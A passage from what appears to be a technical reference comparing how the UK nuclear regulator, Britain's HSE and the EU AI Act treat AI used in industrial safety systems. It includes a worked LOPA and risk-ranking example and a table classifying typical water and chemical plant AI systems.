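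The nuclear paper has no more legal force than the joint guidance. The regulators state that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and each may judge the same AI system differently. It was also written for an industry that already employs many safety engineers. A small water utility, which needs this advice more, is less likely to come across it.

The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since commissioned more detailed work from the consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends analysing the whole system that contains the AI before the AI component itself. Adelard mostly assumes that models stop learning before they enter service, because showing that every possible later change is safe would probably be infeasible in most cases.

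### Britain's Health and Safety Executive

HSE starts from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which has no chemical thresholds. The Act sets goals without prescribing how to reach them, so it applies to any technology. In its current statement on AI, HSE says employers must assess any use of AI that affects workplace health and safety, and reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The assessment should include cyber threats.

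For the water utility, this avoids the gap between the two US rules, because a British employer cannot avoid the duty by keeping a smaller container of chlorine. But HSE does not say in the statement what architecture an AI system needs or how much evidence is enough. It plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI as part of its 2026/27 work.

HSE has been collecting information on how industry uses AI. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE report that drew on about 250 cases and listed control of equipment and process plant among four main areas of use. In March 2026, HSE invited people in critical infrastructure and the process industries to answer a survey on AI in safety-related work (*Health and safety updates*, 2026).

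*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), written by an HSE scientist, adapts HAZOP, fault trees, LOPA and a failure-ranking method to AI. It adds guide words such as "drift", "overconfidence" and "misinterpretation" to HAZOP. Its example is a self-driving factory vehicle, not a process plant, and the views in it are not necessarily HSE policy.

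The ranking scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to set its priority. A vision system that misreads its surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An attack on the sensors scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, the lowest of the four failures listed, despite having the highest severity. The scores are illustrative and other analysts might choose different ones, but the method puts attacks and ordinary failures on one list.

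The LOPA example is more revealing. Drift causes a dangerous navigation error 0.1 times a year. Four safeguards follow: an anomaly detector, a remote operator, a second AI system with different sensors, and an emergency stop button. Chambers gives the second AI system a PFD of 0.01 and each of the others 0.1, so collisions occur

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ times a year,

ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁵.

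Chambers also warns that the detector may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data, but the calculation still gives the detector full credit. Without that credit, the result is 10⁻⁵, which just meets the target. The second AI system's PFD of 0.01 would also need strong evidence. If it were 0.1, the result would rise to 10⁻⁴, ten times the target. The adapted LOPA rightly leads the analyst to question independence, but someone still has to change the numbers if the protection layers are not independent.

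| | Joint guidance | Nuclear regulators' paper | HSE's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences of failure | A table of general risks and impacts | Sort each use by severity of failure and autonomy | Assess any use that affects health and safety |
| Architecture | Failsafes and a return to conventional or manual control | The same idea, plus simple technology, conventional limits on outputs and independent layers | Not specified |
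| Evidence | Testing, validation and monitoring | Testing alone is not enough; analyse gaps in existing standards | Not specified |
| Legal force | None | None | Explains binding duties |

This comparison is our own and does not represent the view of ISA or any other professional body. The nuclear regulators wrote their text before the joint guidance existed, and HSE's statement does not mention the guidance, so neither text assesses the cyber agencies' work.

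### When EU law treats AI as a safety component

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission says the failure of such components could endanger lives and disrupt society. Providers will have to manage foreseeable risks, use suitable training data and design for errors and faults as well as attacks. These requirements are much closer to functional safety than the cyber agencies' advice is.

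In July 2026 the EU changed the definition of a safety component. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the first alternative. AI intended only for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A vendor could therefore say that its learned supervisor only optimises output. The second alternative could still include the supervisor, because a bad setpoint endangers people whatever purpose the vendor states.

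It is uncertain how far that second alternative extends for infrastructure, because the AI must also be "intended" for use as a safety component. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reads the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions that a system must meet together. The preamble to the original Act also excludes components whose only purpose is cybersecurity. On this reference's reading, some typical systems would fall as follows:

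| AI system | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Detects dangerous pressure in a water main and closes a valve | Probably high-risk, because it has a safety function |
| Chooses pump speeds to save electricity at a water works | No safety function; the second alternative might still apply |
| Looks for intruders on the water works' network | Not a safety component |
| Chooses setpoints for the chemical reactor | Outside the infrastructure category, because chemical production is not on the list |

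If the AI Act excludes the pump optimiser, the Act does not require anyone to analyse the optimiser as a possible cause of accidents, as a HAZOP team would. Other laws may require this, such as the EU's Seveso directive on major accidents, which covers large chemical sites.

The 2026 amendments also postponed the high-risk duties. The rules for critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that machinery is now handled separately, and that the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, also from August 2028.

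Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management by AI providers, and were still developing the rest.
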